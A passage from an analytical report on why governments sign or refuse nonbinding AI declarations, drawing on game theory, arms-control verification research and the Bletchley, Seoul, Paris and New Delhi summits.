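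They instead compared each new signatory with a similar state that did not sign. They looked at six-year periods and paired countries with the same record of restrictions over the first four years and similar economic conditions. This gave them 42 to 47 pairs, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to have restrictions, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.9 to 43.1 points. Matching cannot correct for motives that nobody has measured, which was von Stein's original concern. The reply makes a good case that the treaty had some influence, but the size of that influence is very uncertain.

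Both findings apply less well to AI declarations. The IMF vetted its signatories, but summit hosts don't vet theirs, so signing an AI text screens out very few states. Simmons and Hopkins also expect ratifying a treaty to be harder for a government than announcing a policy, because its supporters must agree to binding the government to the policy as well as to the policy itself. Signing a declaration is closer to announcing a policy. Breaches are also harder to detect. Outsiders can see when a state bans foreign payments, but they may never learn how a military uses AI or who carried out a cyber operation that broke a voluntary norm.

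*Treaties and Soft Law Stories, A Reply to Raustiala* (2008), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, points out that treaties, like pledges, rarely come with coercive enforcement. If states keep their treaties to protect their reputations, some of the same pressure could apply to pledges.

### Do voters care about unenforced promises?

Researchers have tested part of this question by asking voters about climate promises. The 2015 Paris Agreement is a treaty, but it resembles an AI declaration because each country sets its own target for cutting emissions and faces no penalty for missing it.

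Tingley and Tomz (2019), in *International commitments and domestic opinion*, asked 2,230 American adults to imagine a future in which the United States had either joined the Paris Agreement and pledged a 25% cut in emissions, or refused to join. Support for making that cut, at a cost to households of $32 a month, rather than doing nothing was 64% without the pledge and 78% with it. The pledge had a larger effect when the alternative was a 10% cut costing $10 a month, raising support for the 25% cut from 36% to 65%. Telling some respondents that the agreement carried no penalties made no difference.

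The size of the pledge also mattered. In an experiment with 1,248 people, a pledge of only 10% reduced the share who preferred a 25% cut to a 10% cut from 36% to 28%, because it made the smaller cut look sufficient. AI declarations carry the same risk, since their pledges are mostly modest.

In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz tested what happens when a government breaks its word. They told 2,884 Americans that the United States had pledged a 25% cut, then gave them different accounts of what it did next. Some respondents also read that many foreign countries had said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

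| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25%, as pledged | 73% | 70% |

Without criticism, a government that fully kept its promise gained only 9 points more approval than one that made a token effort. When foreign governments criticised only the government that fell short, the gap grew to about 30 points. If the government admitted that its critics were right and promised to do more, criticism of a 5% cut lowered its approval by 8 points instead of 22.

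A smaller set of surveys suggests that treaties have a similar effect. In Simmons's 2012 article, reminding respondents that their country had ratified the UN Convention against Torture raised support for following rules against psychological abuse of detainees from 56% to 67% in the United States and from 37% to 50% in Colombia. The respondents were academics and students. The reminder also told them that the treaty outlawed the abuse, so some may have been reacting to the rule rather than to their country's promise.

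These experiments are the best evidence that a nonbinding pledge can constrain a government, but they measure opinions about hypothetical events. Respondents had just read about the promise, whereas few voters are likely to know what their government signed in Seoul or New Delhi. Tingley and Tomz accept that the effect of shaming outside the experiments will depend on whether the public hears about it.

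The climate pledge also set a numerical target, so respondents could see that a 5% cut fell short of 25%. AI declarations are worded too vaguely for voters to make that kind of comparison, and criticism barely changed opinions of a government that seemed to have kept its promise. Voters in a democracy can punish a broken promise when they notice one, but China's leaders face no competitive national elections. This mechanism therefore gives Washington much less reason to trust a Chinese signature than it gives Beijing to trust an American one.

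## When does rivalry make even a voluntary pledge too risky?

A government that keeps a promise while its rival breaks it may end up weaker than if neither had promised anything. This risk grows with how much the rival could gain by cheating and how long the cheating could go unnoticed.

### The security dilemma

No world government protects states from one another. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) used that fact to explain why states that are content with what they have still arm against each other. Many steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, and they respond by arming too. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid foreign coasts and cut off a rival's trade, whatever British ministers intended. Military AI poses a similar problem, since software that helps an air force spot an incoming attack will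 often also help it find targets.

Jervis thought the fear of being exploited, of holding back while the other side does not, drives the security dilemma most strongly. A state that could survive being exploited can wait to see what its rival does. In the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents believed the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought losing the race would make catastrophe almost certain. A broken AI pledge would likewise be only a setback if a lead brings gradual gains that a rival can match, but if a lead brings sudden military dominance, the state that kept its word might never recover.

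Leaders can also overlook the cooperative option. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. The memorandum compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built a railway, and favoured building, but it did not consider the case in which neither did.

### Stag hunt, prisoner's dilemma or chicken?

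Game theorists describe the choice between restraint and racing by ranking its four possible outcomes. In the stag hunt, which Jervis takes from Rousseau, the hunters catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but one who chases a rabbit ruins the hunt for the others. Each hunter prefers the stag and leaves only for fear that someone else will. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by cheating while the other cooperates, so in a single round the rational choice is to cheat. The game becomes chicken when mutual cheating is the worst outcome for both.

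| Outcome for a state (4 is best) | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In a stag hunt, a pledge can help if it reassures the other side. In a prisoner's dilemma, a pledge does little unless states can detect and punish cheating. In chicken, a public promise of restraint can do harm, because a rival that expects a state to give way has a strong reason to race.

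Different AI restraints resemble different games. Keeping humans in charge of launching nuclear weapons is close to a stag hunt, since a machine that misreads a radar signal also endangers the state that owns it. Requiring a person to approve every drone strike is closer to a prisoner's dilemma if the faster side wins battles. A limit on training frontier models is harder to classify because the game depends on how likely developers are to lose control of what they build.

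*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to build superintelligence, AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, is a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' assumption that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, rivals would have reason to attack the project, a system powerful enough to defeat armies could escape control, and whoever commanded it could overturn democracy at home. They conclude that states should prefer that nobody builds it. In their illustrative game, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone.

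With those numbers, restraint is the better choice if a state sees at least a one-in-nine chance (11%) that its rival will also hold back. That threshold depends heavily on the last number, the payoff for holding back alone. If it is −20, to reflect domination by a rival, the required confidence rises to 72%. The game is still a stag hunt, but a government less confident than that would race. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a race might be just as ruinous as domination, which would lower the threshold again. They also concede that no realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs when survival is at stake, so they rely on verification instead of promises.

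### Relative gains

These games assume that a state cares only about its own result. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states also worry when a partner gains more than they do, because that partner may later be a stronger enemy. He wrote a state's satisfaction as U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's and k is how much it minds the difference.

Suppose the ranks in the stag hunt column are payoffs. Mutual restraint gives each state 4, with no gap between them. A state that races alone gets 3 while its rival gets 1, so its satisfaction is 3 + 2k, where k is the weight it gives to the gap. Once k exceeds 0.5, racing alone beats mutual restraint and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's version, k would have to exceed 4 because mutual restraint is worth so much more than any other outcome.

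Critics agreed that concern over relative gains can block cooperation, but thought it did so less often than Grieco supposed. In 1991 Robert Powell argued that unequal gains matter when states can use them to threaten force, and much less when war is too costly to be a real option. Duncan Snidal showed in the same year that the effect is strongest between two states and weakens quickly as more take part. Both points suggest that relative gains should seldom stop dozens of governments from endorsing a text about access to AI. That conclusion is weaker for frontier or military AI, where two countries lead and the gains could be military.

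### How long can cheating stay hidden?

As in the tariff model, states that face a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly can deter cheating by threatening to end cooperation. Suppose that in each round a state earns T = 5 if it cheats while the other cooperates, R = 3 if both cooperate and P = 1 if neither does. The rival notices cheating after L rounds and never cooperates again. The state values each round δ times as much as the one before, where δ is between 0 and 1.

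Restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. Cheating brings 5 for L rounds and 1 in every round after that, which adds up to (5 − 4δ^L)/(1 − δ). Restraint does at least as well when:

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

| Rounds before detection (L) | Minimum δ if cheating pays 5 | Minimum δ if cheating pays 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

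A state with a δ of 0.9 would keep the first bargain if detection took up to six rounds, but the second only if detection took one round.

When a state breaks a pledge by changing software, other states are likely to take a long time to find out. Importers soon notice a higher tariff, but nobody outside an army may notice an update that lets a drone fire without human permission, and the army can reverse the update before an inspector arrives. Other states might learn of the change only when the army uses the drone in war, and by then the threat to stop cooperating is much less effective.

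The formula is also too optimistic for AI in some ways. It assumes the victim can still retaliate after detecting cheating, which would be false if a few rounds of secret work brought dominance. It also assumes no false alarms, but under permanent retaliation a single mistaken accusation would end the deal. A leader who expects the next two years to settle the contest will put little weight on what comes after.

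Jervis suggested using inspections and splitting one large bargain into a series of small ones. Small steps lower T, what a state can gain from a single betrayal. For example, two rivals might begin by exchanging reports of AI accidents, because a state that received a report and sent none in return would gain little.

### Why proof of compliance can be dangerous

Rivals that want a deal should welcome inspections that catch cheating early, so Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain arms races. A state can open its territory until any cheating would be easy to see, and in their model, rivals always reach a deal if this openness does not weaken the state militarily.

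Openness usually has such a drawback. In their model, one state may arm and another monitors it. The monitored state must be open enough for the monitor to catch cheating, but not so open that the monitor learns enough to do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the bargain. If catching cheating requires more openness than this limit allows, no deal can work, even though both sides would be better off with one.

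The main example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspectors could not rule out hidden weapons work at either without learning how to reach him, and the United States was then helping his domestic opponents. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons.

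Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies could see a battleship under construction. Limits on armies or aircraft would have needed inspectors, and the powers never agreed on any. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had run down.

The United States and the Soviet Union found a way to check compliance without exposing too many military secrets in the 1987 treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles. Washington had first demanded inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The negotiators settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that identified banned missiles as they left without revealing technical details of the others. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime, so it's hard to tell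 how much of the agreement was due to the better inspection plan and how much to the new leadership.

### Technologies that are hard to tell apart

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines why arms control is harder for some technologies than for others. Nearly all military technology has civilian uses, so the paper compares technologies on two other properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. When it is low, inspectors need closer access. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When it is high, each inspection reveals more unrelated secrets. A technology that is widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" for arms control.

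Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart, as they did with rockets. Talks in 1964 on freezing missile numbers failed partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s, its missiles sat in underground silos while space rockets still used large, well-known launch sites. The United States and the Soviet Union could then limit missiles without inspections.

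Vaynman and Volpe examined 29 episodes involving 24 technologies and judged that 23 of the episodes strongly support their theory. They placed cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953 in the dead zone. Only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. This pattern fits their theory, though they coded the episodes themselves and only five are in the dead zone. They expect AI to fall there too, and suggest limiting how states use it instead of what they possess.

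### Models, chips and military software

That forecast fits some parts of AI better than others.

| What a pledge would limit | What outsiders can see | What inspectors might also learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and large data centres | Buildings, power supply and some chip sales | Who uses the machines, and for what |
| Frontier models | Little, because a finished model is a file that its owner can copy | Trade secrets and the model itself |
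| Military software | Almost nothing until it is used | Targets, tactics and weaknesses |

Chips offer the best prospects. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their data, so their results provide little evidence about chips. Katzke and Futerman note that a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres, and that a government could keep its military computing elsewhere to protect its secrets. They admit that the plan would be weaker if developers could train such a system across many smaller sites or with much less computing power. They also think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

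AI models are harder to check than missiles. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can confirm independently, and nothing comparable exists for AI. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet provide evidence that all their colleagues would accept. A sensor like the one used for missiles might measure how much computing a training run used without revealing the model, but it would not show the model's purpose.

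*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments might spend billions of dollars to get around any checks. Even strong inspection rights may go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections at short notice when one member suspects another of violating it, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) found that none had taken place.

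Military software combines all these difficulties. To prove that a targeting system always waits for human approval, an army would have to show a rival the system's code and how troops use it, which would help the rival defeat the system.

### Why not sign and cheat?

None of this yet explains why a state would refuse a nonbinding declaration. Such declarations involve no inspections, so signing exposes no secrets. If a state signs and carries on as before, its rival also has no restraint to exploit. A cynical government should therefore sign whatever its rival signs. Rivalry can explain a refusal only if signing itself puts a burden on the state that its rival avoids.

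Some American critics of arms control believe that rivalry makes even a voluntary pledge too risky, because open societies keep promises that closed ones ignore. NIPP (2026), an American think tank focused on nuclear policy, argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations and keeps observing the "spirit" of an agreement long after its opponents have stopped. The surveys on climate pledges lend this some support, since American voters gave weight to a promise that carried no penalties. But the argument is about arms control agreements, which usually set definite limits, unlike AI declarations. It also doesn't explain why China refused to sign in Seoul, since it implies that China could have signed and lost nothing.

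Another reply is that nonbinding texts can become binding rules. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not binding when it was adopted in 1948, but states turned much of it into two treaties in 1966. A government that expects a future AI treaty to be impossible to verify has reason to stop the process early. It also has reason to object early because a state that consistently objects while a rule of customary international law is forming can generally avoid being bound by it. This reply applies to both Washington and Beijing. But either could still refuse the treaty later, and so far AI commitments have been more likely to disappear than to become binding.

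Signing may also narrow a military's options at home. Government lawyers may consider a pledge on human responsibility when they review new weapons, procurement officers may write it into contracts, and engineers can quote it when they object to a project. A state whose armed forces face less scrutiny from lawyers and journalists avoids most of these constraints. This is the best answer to the objection because the constraints don't depend on a foreign government enforcing the text. Their effect is hard to test, since legal advice and procurement decisions are often secret and lawyers can interpret the vague wording in different ways.

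All three replies predict more refusals when a text is specific and concerns weapons that a state is developing. They do not explain changes of position well. The United States and China were already rivals in 2023, when both signed at The Hague and Bletchley, so rivalry alone cannot explain why neither endorsed the military text in 2026. A refusal may also be aimed at voters, companies or allies and have little to do with the rival.

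### When accidents threaten both sides

Rivals have more reason to cooperate if an accident in one country could harm both. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The payoffs used above show how this could be true. Suppose that a state that holds back alone gets 0, and that any race, by one side or both, carries a 15% chance of an accident that loses each state 20. The expected loss of 3 reduces the payoff from racing alone from 5 to 2. That is less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

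Neither side would then want to cheat on a partner it trusted, and slow detection would matter much less. But a state that expected its rival to race would still race, because it would get −2 by racing and −3 by holding back. This also depends on leaders believing in the danger. If one government puts the chance of an accident at 5%, racing alone is worth 4 to it, and it still has a reason to cheat.

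Cold War evidence is mixed on whether a frightening crisis makes rivals more willing to cooperate. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened both superpowers, and within a year they set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow. Yet talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, when the memory of the crisis was still fresh. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that Cold War false alarms did much to make governments more open to arms control.

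The hotline needed no inspections, and neither side could gain much by cheating on it, whereas a missile freeze needed both trust and proof. Some AI commitments resemble the hotline. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can verify that the other is keeping this commitment, but each has good reason to keep it, because a mistaken launch by its own machines would invite retaliation.

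## Why did the United States, Britain and China sign some AI summit declarations and refuse others?

At the civilian summits, the United States and Britain refused to sign only in Paris, and China stayed out only in Seoul. The declarations' demands changed little between summits, but their wording, the hosts and the governments in office changed a great deal.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul leaders' declaration, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
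|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Possible "catastrophic" harm | Cooperation on safety science | Risks to "information integrity" | "Potential security aspects" |
| Rules | "Pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation | Risk-based frameworks | A global dialogue on governance | "Policy frameworks that enable innovation" |
| Rights and inclusion | Human rights, fairness, the digital divide | Human rights, democratic values, rule of law | Human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity | Affordable access; nothing on human rights |
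| Sustainability and the UN | UN development goals | UN development goals | UN development goals, resolutions and compact; AI's energy use | Energy efficiency; nothing on the UN |
| Missing | None of the three | China | United States, Britain | None of the three |

### Bletchley: a warning all three could accept

Britain wanted governments to agree that frontier AI could be dangerous before they argued about remedies. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the aim as identifying "next steps for the safe development of frontier AI". The summit's declaration, published on the UK Government website, has the starkest language on risk of the four. Signatories accepted that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and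 said developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

The Bletchley Declaration warned about the risks of AI but committed its signatories to little. Governments would study the risks together and set their own policies, which could differ with national circumstances. Signing required nothing new of the United States, because two days before the summit Joe Biden had signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results. The declaration also offered poorer countries help with building AI capacity. China signed even though the text refers to human rights and fundamental freedoms, so such language alone may not explain its absence from the Seoul signatories.

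### Seoul: a smaller circle without China

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit. Leaders met by video on the first day and ministers met in person on the second, according to the state newspaper China Daily. Only the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Signed Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI*.

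The Seoul Declaration, as published on the Prime Minister of Canada's website, calls for cooperation "to protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights". The other three declarations, all of which China signed, mention neither democratic values nor the rule of law. China accepted human rights language at Bletchley and again in Paris, so the reference to democracy is a likelier obstacle to its signing in Seoul than the reference to human rights.

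Plans for testing AI models may also have influenced China's decision. The leaders attached to their declaration the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which became the basis for a network of government institutes that test AI models. China had no such institute at the time. The next day the ministers added their plan for shared risk thresholds and, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, agreed to make their testing methods compatible. A Chinese official could reasonably have expected American and British scientists to write most of those tests.

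These are inferences from the texts, and China's absence may have a more mundane explanation. Brazil and Ireland also dropped off the ministers' list. Ireland is unlikely to have seriously objected to the statement, because it belongs to the EU, which endorsed it. China's absence is therefore weaker evidence of an objection than the American and British refusals in Paris.

### Paris: why Washington refused

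France renamed the series the AI Action Summit and widened its scope. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025) lists five topics: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that this left little room for the original subject. Participating organisations had to arrange their own presentations on security threats and companies' safety frameworks, so these took place in hotels around Paris.

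The United States refused to sign the Paris statement, although the summit played down safety, which should have suited the new administration. Vice President JD Vance told the audience, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," according to GZERO's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports. The Paris statement does not contain the word "regulation" and proposes no rules for companies. Vance was probably criticizing European law, as the first bans under the EU's AI Act had taken effect nine days earlier.

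The objections that journalists and analysts reported fit the text better. CSIS describes American discomfort with the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the Times that Washington wanted no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. Of these, the French text left out only existential risk. It kept a section on AI and energy and cited UN resolutions, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the UN's Global Digital Compact. Its signatories reaffirmed a commitment to start a global dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel.

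Even the title of the declaration Vance would have signed, "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", conflicted with Donald Trump's policies. On his first day back in office, three weeks before the summit, Trump had ordered an end to federal diversity programmes and a withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement.

France appears to have made little effort at the end to win American support. Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft dated 30 January and already described an American signature as unlikely. EU governments had discussed successive drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January and received the final one on 4 February. The late change to the sentence on mapping AI governance addressed none of the reported American objections. By then, removing the UN references would have meant asking the EU's member states to approve a different text days before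 the summit, and might have put off other signatories that wanted those references.

China had more reason to like the Paris text than the Seoul one. The Paris text gave the UN a central place and included a focus on open AI models among its principles, a few weeks after an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had drawn worldwide attention. According to PYMNTS, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended and spoke of a "community with a shared future for mankind", a standard phrase of Chinese diplomacy. The text matched what Chinese diplomats advocate elsewhere, so signing it required no concession.

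### Paris: why London refused

Britain complained that the statement contained too little, unlike the United States, which had complained that it contained too much. Britain's official explanation, in a letter from the government minister Twycross (2025) to a member of the House of Lords, was that it "agreed with much" of the text but found that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with "harder questions around national security".

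The complaint has some substance. Britain had founded the summit series to deal with extreme risks, but the Paris text specified only risks to information integrity. Three days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which suggests that its interest in security was real. PYMNTS noted that a British source also told reporters Britain had been unable to amend some of the text's language.

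The British government was reluctant to be more specific. In an April 2025 debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025), Baroness Kramer asked which words Britain had wanted removed, and the minister offered to write with the details. The Twycross letter, sent to a different peer in July, did not identify any.

Britain's refusal raised the suspicion that it wanted to stay close to Washington. Downing Street denied this, and LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* quotes a spokesman saying, "This isn't about the US." The letter offers some evidence for the denial, since Britain signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. A government merely copying American objections would have avoided anything on sustainability. But refusing alongside the United States was also much easier, because critics gave most of their attention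 to Vance.

Britain's decision to sign the New Delhi declaration a year later counts against its explanation for refusing to sign in Paris. The New Delhi declaration has no passage on global governance, and its paragraph on security concerns the security of AI systems rather than national security. By the standard Britain applied in Paris, it should have refused again. The United States also signed in New Delhi, so either British ministers no longer objected to such omissions, or the American decision had always influenced them more than they admitted.

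### New Delhi: why the United States came back

The American signature in New Delhi is the hardest to explain, because the administration had spent the previous months attacking international rules on AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts at "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). Axios (2025) concluded that the country might stay out of any global agreement on dealing with AI disasters.

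Kratsios repeated the message in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. He dismissed climate and equity as ideological obsessions and told other governments that they need not join "purely symbolic" efforts (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). The next day India released a declaration made up almost entirely of voluntary initiatives, and the United States was among its endorsers.

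**The wording had changed.** The New Delhi declaration contains none of the words "United Nations", "human rights", "gender", "governance", "safety" or "risk". It uses "voluntary" ten times, compared with once in the Paris declaration, and its opening section includes a promise to respect national sovereignty. The draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February already had all these features.

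Some of the changes look like careful editing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists inclusion and trusted AI among the themes of the summit's seven working groups. India had named these two groups "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" and "Safe and Trusted AI", but the corresponding headings in the declaration are "Access for Social Empowerment" and "Secure and Trusted AI". Among the governments India hoped to include, the United States was the most likely to object to the words "inclusion" and "safe".

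**India mattered more to Washington than it had a few months before.** Mohan's *India and the United States* (2026) describes a bad year for the relationship, with disputes over tariffs and over Trump's involvement in the India-Pakistan conflict of May 2025. The two governments repaired much of the damage in February 2026. The White House's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026) announced the framework of an interim trade deal. During the summit India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to make semiconductor supply chains less dependent on China. On the day of Kratsios's speech the two countries also signed a bilateral AI text that, as quoted by Dawn, pledged an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". Refusing India's declaration the next day would have spoiled the occasion and gained the United States very little.

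Good relations with India alone were not enough to secure a US signature. India also co-chaired the Paris summit, where the United States refused to sign on 11 February 2025, two days before Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi launched their trade talks.

The United States was trying to sell AI abroad, and a declaration about spreading AI widely and making it affordable could help it do so. In July 2025 Trump had ordered federal agencies to promote exports of American AI, from chips to finished applications. Kratsios told the summit that more than three quarters of the billion people using leading American AI platforms were outside the United States. He announced new finance for poorer countries that wanted to buy American systems, and a technology corps within the Peace Corps to help install them. The Paris statement had supported wider access, but it also called for avoiding market concentration,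 which was less welcome to a government promoting the world's largest AI companies.

The new wording, the trade deal and the export programme coincided, so nobody can measure their separate effects. The wording change was probably necessary, since the administration had refused a text with UN and diversity language even though it was on good terms with the summit's co-chair. The trade deal and the export programme help explain why Washington signed at all.

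Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the United States may be open to voluntary cooperation even as it rejects binding rules and new international bodies. That would make the speech and the signature fairly consistent, except for the remark about symbolic efforts. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was harsher, saying in Dawn's report that American support showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved".

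China endorsed the declaration, although *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* reports that one participant described Chinese attendance as almost nonexistent because the summit overlapped with the Chinese New Year.

### Four explanations, four summits

Vagueness only partly explains which declarations states sign. It fits the endorsements of the vague New Delhi text and China's absence from the more specific ministerial text in Seoul. But the United States and Britain accepted the Seoul text and then refused the Paris statement, which Ó hÉigeartaigh called "a vague, fluffy document" after it leaked. Six Bletchley signatories are missing from the official Paris list: Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United States. At least five of them endorsed the New Delhi text a year later. The Paris and New Delhi texts were both vague and differed mainly in the subjects they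 covered.

Rivalry between the United States and China fits only the Seoul decision, and even there China's absence may have had an administrative cause. Fear of helping a rival should have made both countries most reluctant at Bletchley, where the subject was the dangerous frontier models they were racing to build, but both signed. Rivalry doesn't explain the American refusal in Paris either, because the statement would have restrained nobody and refusing it did nothing to hold China back. New Delhi doesn't test this explanation, since rivals can safely sign a text that makes no demands on either.

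Trump's return to office explains why the United States, which had signed in Seoul, refused nine months later in Paris, but it doesn't explain why his administration signed in New Delhi. In Britain, Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, and the new ministers promised AI legislation that their predecessors had avoided. That should have made them more willing to sign in Paris, yet they refused. Xi Jinping led China throughout, so a change of government can't explain why China did not sign in Seoul.

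The American refusal in Paris makes sense as a costly signal to voters and companies. But an administration that wanted to show its contempt for global governance should have refused in New Delhi as well. One could reply that signing there was a friendly gesture to an Indian audience, but an explanation this flexible can account for any decision after the event. Signalling also explains Britain's refusal poorly, because governments that want to send a signal usually make the message clear, whereas Britain played down its refusal and would not say what it had objected to.

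The change of government and the wording of the declarations together explain the American choices much better than either does alone. The Trump administration would not endorse certain subjects that its predecessor had accepted. The Paris text, which it refused, contained them, and the New Delhi text, which it signed, did not. Britain made the same choice as the United States at every summit, but it hosted or co-hosted the first two, so only Paris and New Delhi are evidence of its motives. China may also have had subjects it would not endorse, including democratic values, but the evidence is weak because it was missing from the signatories only once.

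Switzerland plans to hold the next summit in Geneva in 2027. If that summit's declaration restores the references to the UN and human rights and the Trump administration still signs it, the wording mattered less than the evidence so far suggests.

### What governments and companies did afterwards

The most lasting result of the early summits was cooperation among technical bodies. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley to test models and study their risks, and other governments set up similar bodies. Leaders in Seoul agreed to connect them, and their international network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair.

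The institutes and their network then began to drop the word "safety" from their names. Britain's institute replaced it with "security" in February 2025. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, and the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December. The cooperation continued, and Brookings reported in March 2026 that the American centre was still convening the network. The American administration would not sign the Paris statement but was willing to compare testing methods with nine other members, probably because its own scientists gained from doing so.

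The G7, a group of close allies that does not include China, also retreated from the language of safety. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) found that the G7's 2025 statement on AI does not use the word "safety". The G7's code of conduct for AI developers, produced by its Hiroshima process, survives as a reporting scheme that the OECD runs. Officials updated the scheme in May 2026, but the leaders' texts at the G7 summit in June did not mention it, according to a later Brookings review of the summer's diplomacy.

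Britain's other Bletchley project, an international scientific report on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has continued as the summits' themes have changed. An interim version appeared at Seoul and the first full one shortly before the Paris summit, where, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the organisers gave it a back room. Bengio presented the next edition in New Delhi. According to Brookings, the report covers tests for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises to add particular safeguards once a model can do particular things. The report also acknowledges gaps in the evidence and the immaturity of current tests. The New Delhi declaration does not mention the report, although the signatories agreed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

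The companies' Seoul commitments have had a mixed record. About a dozen developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025, though some were late and the thresholds vary by firm. Governments never agreed on the shared thresholds that would have made the frameworks comparable. In New Delhi the companies made what Fortune (2026) describes as a pair of voluntary commitments, to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These set no limits on dangerous capabilities. The firmest successor to the Seoul pledge is a California law that has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it since January 2026.

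## Why did support for military AI declarations fall?

The military declarations became more specific at each REAIM summit, and the number of states endorsing them fell from 61 in 2024 to 45 in 2026. The civilian declarations, by contrast, gained signatories as their wording grew vaguer. Attendance at the REAIM summits changed much less than endorsements did, so they are a fairer test than the civilian summits of whether precise wording discourages governments from endorsing a declaration.

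### From principles to procedures

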